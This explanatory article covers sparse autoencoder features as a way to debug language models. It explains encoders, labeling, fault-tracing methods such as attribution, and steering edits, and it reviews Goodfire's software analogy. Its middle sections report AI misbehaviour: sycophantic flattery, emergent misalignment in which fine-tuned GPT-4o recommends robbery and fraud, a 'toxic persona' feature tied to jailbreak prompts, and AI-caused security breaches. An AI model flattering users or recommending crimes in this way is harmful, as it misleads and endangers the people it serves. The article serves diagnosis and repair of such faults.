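# Sparse autoencoder features as a means of debugging deployed language models

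## Sparse autoencoder features and the proposal to debug models with them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The SAE rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands or even millions. These components, called features, often match something a person can name, such as flattery, a famous bridge or a security flaw in code. SAEs come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks, and researchers first used them to understand language models.

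Some researchers and companies now want to use these features to repair models as well. If a deployed model flatters its users or writes insecure code, an engineer would find the features behind the fault, change them, and check that the fault is gone, much as a programmer fixes a bug. Whether this can work depends largely on what a feature is, and therefore on how a language model stores information.

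### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers set during training. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. Each layer computes another list of the same length and adds it to the list it received. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

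An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, so the activation for "bank" can reflect a river mentioned two sentences earlier. The layer's other mechanism, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and processes each token separately. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026).

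All the layers share this stream. No part of it is reserved for a particular layer or purpose, and nothing in the model records which later layers depend on what an earlier one added.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Early work on image models suggested that an engineer could not debug a model just by listing the neurons active during a fault and looking up what each one stood for. That would work, without any need for SAEs, if each neuron stood for one thing, but some respond to several. The most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. An engineer who switched one off to remove one behaviour would risk disturbing everything else it responds to.

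The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which builds on the linear representation hypothesis. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can also represent more concepts than that space has dimensions, by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) builds on both ideas. In that study, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models.

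Suppose a model uses superposition to store three concepts, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It can use three directions spread evenly around a circle, with (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To record A with strength 2, it stores (2, 0). To read a concept back, one multiplies the stored pair by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds the products. This gives 2 for A and −1 for each of the others, which is exactly right if negative readings count as zero. The readings become inaccurate when concepts occur together. If A and B both have strength 2, the stored pair is (1, 1.73), and each reads as 1 instead of 2. If all three have strength 2, they cancel to (0, 0). The scheme therefore works well only if concepts rarely occur together. Neither stored number can be interpreted on its own, because the first rises with A and falls with B or C, while the second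 rises with B and falls with C.

Two numbers have little room for three concepts, but an activation of several thousand numbers has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has numbers, so any two directions interfere only slightly. Most concepts are also absent from most text, which further limits interference. Cammarata now rejects superposition as the explanation for the image-model neurons, and Shone and Dunlap report that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. But the people who designed SAEs started from the superposition hypothesis, and the design follows from it.

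### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. Templeton and colleagues use the following form. Let x be an activation, a list of D numbers, and let the SAE have F features, where F is much larger than D. The encoder computes an activation value for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D learned weights, aᵢ is a single learned number, and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation as in the example above. ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

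x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The list b is the same for every input. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, which the feature adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the learned numbers so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a large set of activations:

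‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the squared size of the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes every active feature in proportion to how much it contributes, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ were zero, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of features and rebuild it almost perfectly, but there would be little reason to expect any single feature to mean anything. If λ were very high, the SAE would use hardly any features and rebuild very little. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, prevents training from lowering the penalty without changing the output, which it could otherwise do by shrinking all the feature activation values and lengthening the decoder directions to match.

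The ReLU form above is the simplest of several variants. JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a threshold learned for each feature, and TopK keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

Because the decoder is a plain sum, an engineer can change a feature's activation from f to c by adding (c − f) times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Each SAE learned a set of features, called a dictionary. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest stayed inactive, which leaves roughly 12 million active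 features in the largest.

The three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is a large share for so few active features, but it leaves up to 35% in the reconstruction error, and no feature will represent a fault whose cause lies there. An SAE trained on one layer may also miss what the model computes in other layers. More compute helps, since the loss fell steadily, roughly as a power law, as Templeton and colleagues used more compute for training. But the loss does not directly measure whether features are meaningful. The team had no gold-standard measure of dictionary quality, so they used the loss as a proxy because dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features.

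### How features get their labels

Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

The passages that most strongly activated feature 31164353 in the largest Claude dictionary nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Pictures of the bridge also activated it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. To check the label, Templeton and colleagues gave another model, Claude 3 Opus, a scoring rubric and asked it to rate how well the label fitted about a thousand examples on which the feature was active. They did the same for three more features, which they labelled as brain sciences, popular tourist attractions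 and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus judged the text highly consistent with the label where activation values were high. The fit was worse at lower values. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The team had picked these four features because they were straightforward to interpret, so the results don't show how well labels fit a typical feature.

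The scores measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Specificity may be enough for understanding a model, but debugging requires both, because a feature that is active in only half of the cases of flattery will explain at most half of the complaints about it.

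A correct label can also mislead about what a feature does. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet included some for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and security vulnerabilities in code. The vulnerability features were active on both flawed code and abstract discussion of such flaws. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature's high activation on text about lying is evidence about the text, so researchers have to change the feature and observe the output to learn whether it affects what the model writes.

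### The proposal

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and research, has pressed the comparison with software harder than any other company. It describes its goal as AI "that can be understood, debugged, and shaped like software". Its chief executive, Eric Ho, made the case at length in July 2025, in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. One of his examples is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot flattered people extravagantly and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, but Ho thinks they lacked the tools to diagnose the problem. He writes that when a model breaks, "we don't get error messages pointing to specific problems", and that developers simply retrain it on different data.

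Programmers have better tools for debugging ordinary software. When a program crashes, they get a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time. A debugger lets them stop the program and inspect its variables. A version-control system such as Git shows them which lines changed between a working version and a broken one. Ho wants an equivalent of each for neural networks, and also wants to be able to remove or modify particular features and mechanisms in a trained model. He acknowledges that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour such methods can explain.

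The Qwen team at Alibaba, which publishes a widely used family of open models, uses similar language, presenting the features in its own SAE collection, Qwen-Scope, as "development tools". In April 2026, Goodfire released a commercial platform called Silico, on which customers can decompose a model into features and have an AI agent plan and run experiments on it. Goodfire's slogan on the product page is *Build AI models the way you write software*. On another page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company promises a move "from guess-and-check to closed loop control".

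Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher, disputed this in MIT Technology Review's article on Silico, arguing that the tool only adds precision to the alchemy. His objection is serious. An engineer can calculate what load a wider beam will bear before building it, whereas alchemists had to work by trial and error. A tool for making smaller and better-aimed changes improves trial and error, which is useful, but it does not by itself let anyone predict what a change will do.

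Goodfire also uses methods other than SAEs. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath emphasised a shift away from SAEs towards methods that study the geometric shapes in which a model arranges its concepts. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had debugged the training of Ai2's open models by tracing unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire's successes are therefore not always evidence for debugging with SAE features.

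There is clear demand for some kind of debugging. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time, its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire and considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI did not buy Goodfire, but on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from within. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform on the internals of OpenAI's models, with "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" as the main objective, and will report primarily to OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in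 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work but was glad of the extra help with interpretability.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. For years it aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), the team now prioritises work that can help with safety soon, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that investigators have had to establish why models acted as they did in real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems.

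### Five requirements

For the comparison with software to be more than a slogan, it has to commit its proponents to something that an experiment could refute. Goodfire's own statements supply most of what is needed. Ho wants to trace problems to their root causes and to fix them robustly with surgical edits. In February 2026, in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company added that it wants to specify a model's behaviour "in a way that generalizes to new contexts". A further condition comes from ordinary software practice, where a repair stays in the code until somebody takes it out. Put together, they make five requirements:

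1. An engineer can trace a given fault to particular features.
2. Changing those features repairs the fault.
3. The repair holds on inputs that the engineer did not use to find it.
4. Little else about the model changes.
5. The repair survives later edits, further training and the move to the next version of the model.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose a model praises every business plan users show it, and an engineer finds that a feature labeled "flattery" is highly active in these conversations. The feature may be active because the users flatter the model, in which case the tracing has failed. Or it may be one of several features that contribute to the praise, so the model keeps praising plans after the engineer sets it to zero. The edit may work on business plans but fail on poems, or on business plans in Portuguese. It may work everywhere but also leave the model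 unable to congratulate someone on a new baby. Even if all this works, the developer may release a new model three months later with different activations, to which the old dictionary no longer applies.

Programmers face versions of all these problems, but they have several aids that a language model does not provide, the most important of which is the specified interface. A function's interface specifies what it takes in and what it returns, and the programmer can list every place that calls it. If the function still meets its specification after a repair, the rest of the program should work as before. A feature has no such specification. It adds its decoder direction to a stream that all later layers read, and no document lists which layers use it or for what. It resembles a global variable, which any part of a program may read or overwrite. Programmers learn early to avoid global variables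 because a change in one place can cause a failure in a distant part of the program.

Superposition makes this worse because the variables themselves overlap. In the example with three concepts and two numbers, suppose B is present with strength 2 and A is absent. If an engineer adds 2 units of A, the reading for B falls from 2 to 1, even though the engineer did not edit B directly. In a real model, the overlap between any two directions is far smaller, but there are millions of directions, and a strong edit changes the reading for every one that is not exactly at right angles to it.

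A programmer also works on the program itself. Source code is complete, and its names come from people who knew what each part was meant to do. A dictionary of features is an approximate description made afterwards, often of only one layer, and its labels are guesses based on examples. Software also usually has a specification, or at least an agreed idea of the right output, so a test can show whether a sorting function works. How much praise a mediocre business plan deserves is a matter of judgement. Engineers must therefore choose a measure of flattery before they can decide whether an edit has worked, and the verdict may depend on their choice. In version control, a diff of a program may show three changed lines, whereas a round of training can slightly alter billions of weights, with no comments to explain the changes.

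Language models are easier to debug than conventional software in one respect. Ho points out that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activations, and can run as many controlled experiments on it as they can pay for. They can give a model the same input twice, change a single feature the second time, and compare everything that follows. Programmers often lack this access and control when a fault appears once a month on a customer's server and never in the office.

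## Tracing a failure to particular features

Engineers can test whether a feature is behind a fault by rerunning the model with that feature changed. A fair test requires the model to write many answers and a judge to grade them, and a dictionary may hold two million features, so researchers first use a quick score to draw up a shortlist and test only those features. They score features by how strongly they activate on the bad output, how much they differ between good and bad examples, how much they change between two versions of a model, or by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a given output.

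### Ranking by activation on the bad output

The simplest search is to run the SAE over a transcript of the failure and list the features with the highest activations. If a model has praised a hopeless business plan, the list will probably include features for business, money and polite English, because the text contains all of them. It may also include a feature for praise but, as with the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a high activation does not show that the feature affects what the model writes.

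Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature that responds to a concept also produces it. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly detects patterns in the text a model reads, and an output feature if it mainly promotes certain tokens in the text the model writes. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction favours most. They find these with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from activations to tokens directly to that direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," sharply increase the feature's activation, and measure how much the most favoured token on the list gains in probability, weighted by its rank.

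Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features dominated the first half of the layers, and output features dominated the last third. One early feature activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When they turned it up very high, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a late layer, with an input score of zero, promotes the word "hair". Turning it up moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

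Labels usually come from the passages that activate a feature, so an engineer who searches by label is likely to find features that respond to the input rather than ones that affect the output. Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, which measure whether a feature promotes a fixed list of tokens. On AxBench, a public benchmark for steering (changing activations while the model runs to change its output), they report scores two to three times those previously published for SAEs. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because their own run without it also beat the published figures. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The output score is hard to apply to many faults, such as flattery, that have no fixed vocabulary.

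### Contrasting good and bad examples

Features for business and polite English drop out of the list if an engineer compares bad answers with good answers on the same subject. The usual score is Cohen's d, which for each feature is

d = (mean activation on bad examples − mean activation on good examples) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the feature's activation, pooled over the two sets. A large d means that the feature separates the sets well. It will also be large for a feature that detects anything else on which the sets happen to differ.

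Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, showed how serious this problem can be. They searched in the same way, but for features of reasoning rather than of a fault. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination.

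The researchers tested 248 of the features that passed, using Gemini 3 Pro to write counterexamples. For every feature, Gemini wrote non-reasoning text that activated it and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. Many of the features detected stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The standard was strict, because a feature failed if a capable adversary could find a handful of exceptions within ten rounds, and few labels of any kind might survive that. Still, a feature that detects "Let's break down" is unlikely to cause bad reasoning. When the researchers amplified three of the top features in one model, accuracy on two hard tests never rose, and in one case it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%.

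Ma and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the sparsity penalty. Suppose every reasoning text adds 1 unit along a single direction for a stock phrase, while the reasoning itself adds a vector of length about 1, spread evenly over 100 directions in a different pattern each time. Each of those directions then receives about 0.1. A penalty that sets every contribution below 0.2 to zero will keep the phrase and delete nearly all of the reasoning. Faults such as flattery or poor judgement may vary just as much in form. If so, an engineer could find an SAE feature for "Great question!" but none for the judgement behind it.

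Closely matched examples reduce the risk, but the highest-scoring features are still not always the most useful. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by statistical rank gave suboptimal steering across several tasks and methods. SAEs often split one concept among several features, and some lower-ranked features steered about as well as higher-ranked ones with similar directions.

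### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If a fault appeared after a known round of training, engineers can give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts and look for the features that changed. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses this method to study emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after a finished model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of bad data about a narrow subject. In one example, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model's first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

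To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. The search had four steps:

1. They ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation of every token. Another model graded the answers for misalignment.
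3. They kept the 40 features with the strongest effect and, for each, looked for the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment at that strength.

The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth by activation. None of the nine features above it made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. The team would have blamed the wrong features if they had relied on the activation ranking alone.

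That strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or the villain of a story, and on prompts that try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards by giving it a new personality. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Steering the original model with this feature also made every set of bad advice more probable under the model and almost every set of good advice less probable. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore rewards a model for activating the feature, which would strengthen it.

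This is the best-documented case of tracing a fault to a feature, because the evidence covers the change in activation, the effect of steering in both directions and the influence of the training data. The diagnosis is still incomplete. Subtracting the feature removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI reports that it did not do the same for the model trained on bad legal information. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that a controlled intervention supports a causal claim about the intervention, but explaining what the unmodified model does takes further evidence.

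The same symptom can have different causes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some versions gave misaligned answers, mostly alongside incoherent ones. The toxic persona feature was not very active in those models, so an engineer who edited it in response to the misaligned answers would have targeted the wrong cause.

The researchers point out that their case was easy because they knew about the fault, could reproduce it, had prompts that exposed it, and were studying a short round of training on a narrow subject. To see how much the ranking depended on the test prompts, they repeated it with examples from the fine-tuning data alone. The four features that had been strongest in steering still ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the original ten fell out of the top 1,000. An engineer without a test for the fault would have to find the responsible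 features by reading their labels. Features might still give early warning, since the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. The feature that fell most is active on explanatory, practical writing and on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Increasing this "assistant persona" feature's activation brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Increasing other features in this group also reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent.

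However, turning these features down in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that they protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature drives it. The feature that best repairs a fault may therefore not be the one that caused it. An engineer who looked only at features that became more active would have missed the cleanest repair in the study.

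An independent project found similar features in two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes how the researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and shortlisted the 200 features, out of 131,072, whose directions best matched the average change in activations. They then picked ten per model that looked relevant to misalignment. Ablating these ten features (setting their activations to zero) considerably reduced misaligned answers in each model but did not eliminate them. In Llama, the ten features also became more active after fine-tuning on good advice, although less so. Part of the increase therefore came from fine-tuning itself, which the researchers could detect only by using a control model trained on good data.

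A longer or broader round of training may change a model so much that its old SAE no longer fits. Researchers then often use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), crosscoder training favours features that both models share over the differences a debugger needs, because shared features reduce the total error most. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

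### Attribution

By December 2025, OpenAI's own researchers considered activation differences insufficient for two reasons (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*). The features that change most may not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on them may omit the ones that do. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which has the fault, and an engineer often has only the faulty one.

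Attribution needs only the faulty model. It takes an answer the model gave and estimates how much less probable that answer would have been without a given feature. Let L be the loss on that answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable. Let aₜ be the activation at token t of the prompt, dᵢ the decoder direction of feature i, and ā the average activation over a large range of prompts. The product aₜ · dᵢ measures how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. To remove whatever is unusual about this prompt in that direction, one would replace aₜ · dᵢ with its average, ā · dᵢ, run the model again and record how much L rises.

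Doing this for two million features would take two million runs per token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current activation:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here gₜ is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each number in aₜ changes. The product gₜ · dᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes along the feature's direction, and the factor on the right is how far the activation is above its average in that direction. δᵢ,ₜ approximates the rise in loss that the replacement would cause. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradient, which is used for every feature.

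Suppose the activation along a feature's direction is 5, the average is 1, and the loss falls by 0.1 for each extra unit. The attribution is then 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, removing the feature's excess would cut that probability by about a third. A feature scores high only if it promotes the answer and is unusually strong on this prompt. The "primary" feature would therefore score low, because it was active but had almost no effect on the output. The score also excludes features that could have produced the answer but were not active, which a ranking by gradient alone would include.

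The linear approximation can mislead when a feature is already so strong that a little more or less of it makes no difference. The gradient is then close to zero, and so is the attribution, even though removing the feature entirely might change the answer. The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it scores a direction in the activation whether or not the SAE counts the feature as active there.

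To isolate a fault, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a bad and a good answer to the same prompt, calculated the difference in each feature's attribution between them, and averaged the differences over many such pairs. They tested this on one model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of answers from the first and 148 from the second. For each fault, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation, and steered with each feature individually. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could reduce the fault in the faulty model or produce it in a healthy one, and the average effect was larger.

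One feature came first in both attribution rankings. It also produced each fault more strongly than any other tested feature, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". They were surprised that both faults had the same top feature, since malice and excessive agreement seem like opposite failings.

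The overlap could mean that the two faults share a cause, so one repair might fix both. It could also mean that the feature pushes a model towards extreme answers of any kind, and that the prompt determines which kind. In that case, an engineer who named the feature as the cause of undesirable validation would be right about its effect but would have learned little about why this particular model validates people.

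### How far the scores can be trusted

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) compare such scores with the effects of interventions. They prove that scores based only on activations and outputs cannot in general determine what an edit will do. In one of their examples, two features always have the same activation on ordinary text, but the model uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More ordinary text would not reveal the difference, because the two activations would still be identical.

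The researchers then measured the gap in four language models, using tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. For each feature, they fitted a line predicting the output from the feature's activation. The effect computed from the gradient was typically 3 to 5% of the line's slope. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less probable in 91 to 97% of the cases where anything changed. The fitted line was correct in 17 to 35%, although the comparison is somewhat harsh because a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

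In one case, which the team picked as an illustration after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

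Guo and colleagues still recommend activation-based scores for finding candidate features, but object to using them as evidence of what an edit will do. Attribution worked well for edits up to a feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that level its error exceeded half the predicted effect for most features. Engineers therefore have to test strong edits at full strength.

Ablating each feature directly, instead of using the approximation, can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of an SAE for GPT-2 by how much the model's predictions worsened without each one. They then retrained the SAE from a different random start. Of the 50 most important features, 47 had no counterpart in the new SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

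A few extremely large values in the model's activations cause this problem by making one direction dominate all the others. An SAE can represent that direction with many features whose other components cancel out, and each training run finds a different set. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important even though it is mostly an accident of training. Leaving such features out of the ranking largely solves the problem, which barely affected the two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested. Delisle and Tan measured damage to predictions on general text. Comparing a good and a bad answer to the same prompt may be less vulnerable to the problem, because general damage should affect both answers.

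Engineers may also want to know what activated the feature behind a failure. An attribution graph extends the first-order approximation to links between features in successive layers, so engineers can trace the output back through them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, November 2026) found that these links are fragile in TopK SAEs. For example, if k is 2, only two features can be active at once. If three features score 5, 3 and 2.9, and an upstream edit lowers the 3 to 2.8, the second feature drops out and the third jumps from zero to 2.9. Because a standard graph treats the selected features as fixed, it misses the switch and predicts only a small drop in the second feature's activation.

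Such switches are common. In five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. On one pair, the median error of the standard graph was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li reduced this to 0.121 with a "margin graph", which selects the features again after applying the predicted changes. But when he used the predicted features to forecast the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, the margin graph did worse than the standard one, with an average error of 0.285 against 0.146. Predicting no change gave 0.237. The forecast left out a shift in the reconstruction error, which had cancelled much of the apparent change in features inside the model.

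A graph can therefore be right about which features switch on and still explain the output poorly. The problem was much smaller in SAEs that use plain ReLU, and nobody knows yet whether it is as bad in large models. OpenAI's attribution scores avoid it because they go straight from a direction to the output without passing through a second dictionary. For anyone who needs the whole chain, Li's timings suggest that rerunning the relevant part of the model is both exact and faster when there are only a few suspected features. On a data-centre chip, rerunning it for 48 edits took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3.

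## Changing features while the model runs

An engineer who suspects a feature is causing a problem can change it without altering the model's weights. The software running the model pauses after one layer, computes a new activation from the old one, and passes the new one to the next layer. An operator can switch the edit on or off at any time, as Morise notes in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026).

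### Addition, clamping and ablation

The simplest edit is addition. The engineer picks a strength s and adds that multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation of every token:

x′ = x + s dᵢ

A negative s subtracts the direction. Wang and colleagues used both signs in their tests of the toxic persona feature.

Clamping forces the feature's activation to a chosen value a on every token. Templeton and colleagues first run the SAE on the activation x and set aside the reconstruction error, r = x − x̂. They then rebuild the activation with a in place of fᵢ(x), and add r back. Before and after the edit, the activation is

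x = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + r

x′ = b + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + a dᵢ + r

If one subtracts the first line from the second, everything cancels except the terms for feature i:

x′ = x + (a − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is at each token. The cancellation works only because r appears in both lines. Without r, the later layers would receive only the SAE's approximation of the activation. The output could then change even if a equaled the feature's current value, and the engineer would not know whether the edit or the missing r had caused the change.

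Ablation is clamping with a = 0. It subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ, so it does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive.

If an engineer clamps a flattery feature to 5, the edit moves the activation by −3 along the decoder direction on a token where the feature's value is 8, and by +5 where it is 0. The same setting can therefore reduce flattery in a gushing conversation and add it to a conversation about tax law that had none. One-sided clamps avoid this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tried a clamp that only raises the feature, and an engineer who wants to restrain a feature could cap it instead.

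| Edit | Push where the feature is at 8 | Push where the feature is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | +5 | +5 |
| Clamp to 5 | −3 | +5 |
| Raise to at least 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Cap at 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Ablate | −8 | 0 |

Addition requires only the feature's decoder direction. The other edits also require the feature's current activation, so part of the SAE must run alongside the model. That part is one row of the encoder for a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, but the whole encoder for a TopK SAE, because whether one feature is active depends on the scores of all the others.

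The encoder never produces a negative feature activation, but an engineer can still clamp a feature to a negative value, which pushes the model's internal activations in the opposite direction. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that is active on many kinds of errors in code, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When they clamped it to a large positive value on correct code, Claude 3 Sonnet made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These results are evidence that the feature affects how the model handles errors, but the negative clamp would make a poor repair, since a programming assistant that overlooks bugs is worse than one that reports them. With a small addition to the prompt, the same negative clamp led the model to rewrite the code correctly,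 though Templeton and colleagues warn that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

### Choosing the strength

Templeton and colleagues measure steering strength in multiples of the highest activation the feature reached on the SAE's training data. They usually tried values between −10 and 10, and typically had to go beyond the observed range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, while steering changes only that feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token.

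Needing such high values makes debugging harder. The feature never reaches them on ordinary text, so the examples used to label it give little indication of what setting it that high will do. Guo and colleagues' attribution estimates were also unreliable by five times the maximum. In practice, engineers generate answers at many strengths, have a judge grade them, and keep the strength that scores best.

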